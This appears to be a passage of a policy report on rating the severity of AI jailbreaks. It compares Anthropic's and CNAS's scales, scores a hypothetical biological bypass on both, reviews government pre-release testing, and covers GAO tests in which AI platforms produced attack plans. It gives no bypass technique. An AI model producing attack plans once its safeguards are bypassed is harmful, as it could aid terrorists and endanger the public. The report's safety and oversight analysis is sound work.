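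Assessors add the four scores to get a level from 0 to 4, where each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. They may raise the level but never lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes worked examples, including a publicly shared bypass that works for many offensive tasks (level 4) and an exercise found in common tutorials (level 0). Anthropic promises to begin deploying stopgap protections against the most severe bypasses as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

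The rule against lowering a score keeps a company from minimizing an embarrassing result after the calculation, but it does less to prevent lenient scoring at the start. A developer that scores the capability gain as zero never has to consider the other three criteria.

CNAS designed its scale for governments, and it covers all subjects. It also has four criteria:

- **Universality** runs from a single request, through many requests in one field, to many requests across several fields.
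- **Depth** is whether the bypass works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation or in long tasks that the model carries out by itself.
- **Unlocks** is how dangerous the resulting content is, from harmless or already available material to help with severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach.
- **Diffusion** is how many people can obtain or reproduce the bypass, from one sophisticated team to anyone who reads a published version.

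CNAS gives no formula for combining these. It wants CAISI and the NSA to receive reports, reproduce each bypass, test it on other companies' models and then choose a response. The responses range from patching the bypass to cutting off public access. In between, a developer could fix its safeguards more broadly or limit the model to people who have verified their identity. The government could also protect likely targets, which in cybersecurity means securing the systems attackers would go after.

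The most useful part of this plan is that government staff would reproduce the bypass themselves. In June, the public had Anthropic's tests and the government's assurance about its source. No neutral party had published a finding that could show which was right.

### Scoring a biological bypass

Suppose a tester reports a biological bypass with the ratings below. The case is invented, and the ratings are its only details.

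| Scale | Criterion | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability gain | 4, the maximum |
| Anthropic | Breadth | 0 |
| Anthropic | Ease of weaponization | High for skill with the model, low if laboratory work counts |
| Anthropic | Discoverability | 0 |
| CNAS | Universality | Lowest |
| CNAS | Depth | Lowest |
| CNAS | Unlocks | Highest |
| CNAS | Diffusion | Lowest |

This bypass gets no points on two of the four criteria in Anthropic's scale. Its total would probably fall short of the top level, even though the answer is as dangerous as the scale allows. Assessors could still raise the level, because Anthropic lists a single very severe output as a reason to do so. The final rating would therefore depend mostly on their judgment.

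On CNAS's scale, the bypass receives three of the lowest ratings and one of the highest. There is no rule for weighing them, so one official could ask for a quiet repair and another could order the model offline, and both could say they had followed the scale. If the tester then published the bypass, diffusion and discoverability would rise from the lowest rating to the highest, and the case for a strong response would be much clearer on either scale.

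The scales are still useful despite both results, because they would show the two officials exactly what they disagree about. Here, they disagree about how much one terrible answer should count when very few people can get it.

A cybersecurity scale would also underrate the danger of helping novices in biology. Anthropic describes capability gain as help that is useful to experts "and not only novices", so the scale gives little credit for helping novices. This makes sense for hacking, where basic tools are widely available, but in biology the lower thresholds of both Anthropic and OpenAI concern people with limited training.

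Ease of weaponization is also ambiguous, as the table shows. Anthropic defines it by a person's skill with AI models, since exploit code may run as soon as the model has written it. Someone who gets an answer about biological weapons still has to find materials and do laboratory work, perhaps for months. A biological scale would need a separate criterion for these steps, and assessors would have to score it using the disputed evidence about tacit knowledge.

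The capability gain is also much harder to check. Anthropic could give the same code to eight other models and see whether they found the same flaw. But nobody can safely test whether instructions for a weapon work, so assessors would need specialists to compare different models' answers, and specialists disagree. A comparison like the one that helped end the Fable 5 dispute would probably take longer and convince fewer people.

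Repairs also do less good in biology. When a model reveals a software flaw, the owner can fix it, and the discovery may leave everyone safer. A developer can block a biological bypass, but the people who used it keep the answers they got. A biological scale should therefore account for how long the bypass was open and whether the developer's logs record anyone using it.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes a similar point from the history of computer security. The industry has long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The score leaves out whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and how exposed a particular system is. The US government has stopped using it as the main basis for repair deadlines. According to the newsletter, a scale for bypasses will likely have the same weakness unless it considers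 what the model can do in each setting. For example, a biological bypass would be more serious in a model that controls laboratory equipment.

Resilient Cyber also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale that developers own and apply to their own models. Its author would prefer an independent standards body, but has an interest in the matter, having helped to found one of the alternative scoring projects. Critics make the same objection to developers' thresholds, and Anthropic's role in the Fable 5 dispute shows why the objection matters.

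### Testing models before release

US officials can test some AI models before release, without waiting for a reported bypass. In early May 2026 the Trump administration added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its programme for testing unreleased models, according to Rozen and Godoy's *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*. Anthropic had worked with the government on such tests for almost two years. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

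Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards so that it can look for national security risks. A count of 40 evaluations is therefore weak evidence that the government knows how well the safeguards work.

After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised designated officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with staff to help them and computing power for their research. It also promised to notify the government of significant bypasses and let it test the repairs. If Anthropic keeps these promises, officials will hear about a serious biological bypass that no state law requires the company to report. But these are only one company's promises, and that company decides which bypasses are significant.

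On June 2, ten days before the Fable 5 directive, President Trump signed a broader executive order that required agencies to create a voluntary framework by August 1 for reviewing the most advanced models before release. It also required a classified process for measuring the models' cybersecurity abilities to determine which ones count as "covered frontier models". A model that was exceptional at biology but ordinary at hacking might therefore not qualify. Such a model could still be tested under CAISI's separate agreements with developers, which cover biological and chemical risks.

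The UK's AI Security Institute puts more of its effort than CAISI into the safeguards themselves, and has published more about how long bypasses take. But a developer can still release a model after the Institute has bypassed its safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

These arrangements leave out most terrorist misuse. CAISI's agreements concern cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so they do not cover someone planning a bombing. The US government appears to have no plan to measure systematically how models respond to people who want help with a terrorist attack. This gap matters for chemical and biological attacks too, because the attacker still has to choose a target, buy supplies and avoid the police. A test limited to scientific questions would miss help with the non-scientific parts of a plan. Amazon's trial found such help for chemical weapons.

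### Reactions to the GAO tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested part of this gap at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. Its investigators obtained plans from AI platforms for attacks with explosives and on the power grid. Hassan said that without action by Congress, a major attack planned with AI is a matter of "when — not if". *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that she will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and has promised that one of her first hearings will be about AI risks.

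GAO's tests can't support a forecast that strong. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*, reports that GAO tried only one scenario on each platform. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, said this was not a statistically significant sample, but he also said that on the platforms tested, "those safeguards didn't work". GAO made no recommendations, so Hassan's committee will have to work out its own remedy.

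None of the four companies appears to have denied that a determined person can get past its safeguards. Anthropic accepted the general point but said it could not verify GAO's findings. Google and OpenAI stressed that GAO had tested older models, and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. All four told GAO they had taken steps since the spring to improve their models and safeguards, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports.

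The companies may well be right that their newer products are safer, but a company could give the same answer to almost any careful government audit. Investigators ran these tests in April, GAO published the results in November, and developers now release models every few months. The companies' answer would be more persuasive if they let GAO repeat the tests on current models.

GAO did not disclose which platform produced which plan, and it removed details that might help an attacker. That was a sensible precaution, but readers can't tell which company has the most to fix. Hassan's committee could privately ask GAO for that information and publicly ask each company what it changed.

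### Whether this amounts to unwritten licensing

The executive order describes its framework as voluntary and says it creates no licensing requirement. But an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare describes the result as a de facto licensing system, citing the action against Fable 5 and OpenAI's decision to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The restoration of Mythos 5 supports the charge. Anthropic restored access for certain American organisations only after the government approved, and then had to coordinate with officials about adding others. For those weeks, at least, the company needed permission to supply its own product. Other developers saw this and may now find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request.

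On the other hand, the government has used export controls this way against only one developer, and it removed them in less than three weeks. A licensing system would normally require every developer to get approval before every major release, and no public rule requires this. Officials also need a way to act quickly if a bypass does give people practical help with a biological weapon, and a six-month process would be too slow.

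Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that the June directive did not follow a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had a commercial reason to say so, but it asked for the government's power to be set out in writing rather than for freedom from control. The public seems to gain little from leaving the rules unwritten. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so developers that want to comply can't fully plan for it and outsiders can't judge whether officials apply it evenly.

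### How to settle these disputes

CAISI could test the severity scales on twenty bypasses that developers have already repaired, including some from biology. The developer's staff, government scientists and outside specialists would each rate them without seeing the other groups' scores. If the groups usually chose the same level, Congress could reasonably tie government action to the rating. If they were often two levels apart, a scale would quantify disagreements like the one between Anthropic and the Commerce Department in June without resolving them.

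The Commerce Department could also publish its own assessment of the Amazon report, now that Anthropic has blocked the method. The department would need to explain what an attacker could get through the bypass but not from weaker models.

The administration could clarify whether it is in effect licensing models by reporting how many releases it has asked developers to delay or limit since June, and why. If it had made one or two such requests, each after a serious finding, the action against Fable 5 would look like an emergency measure. If developers had waited for an official's agreement before releasing most major models, the United States would already have a licensing system, and Congress would have to decide whether to write it into law.
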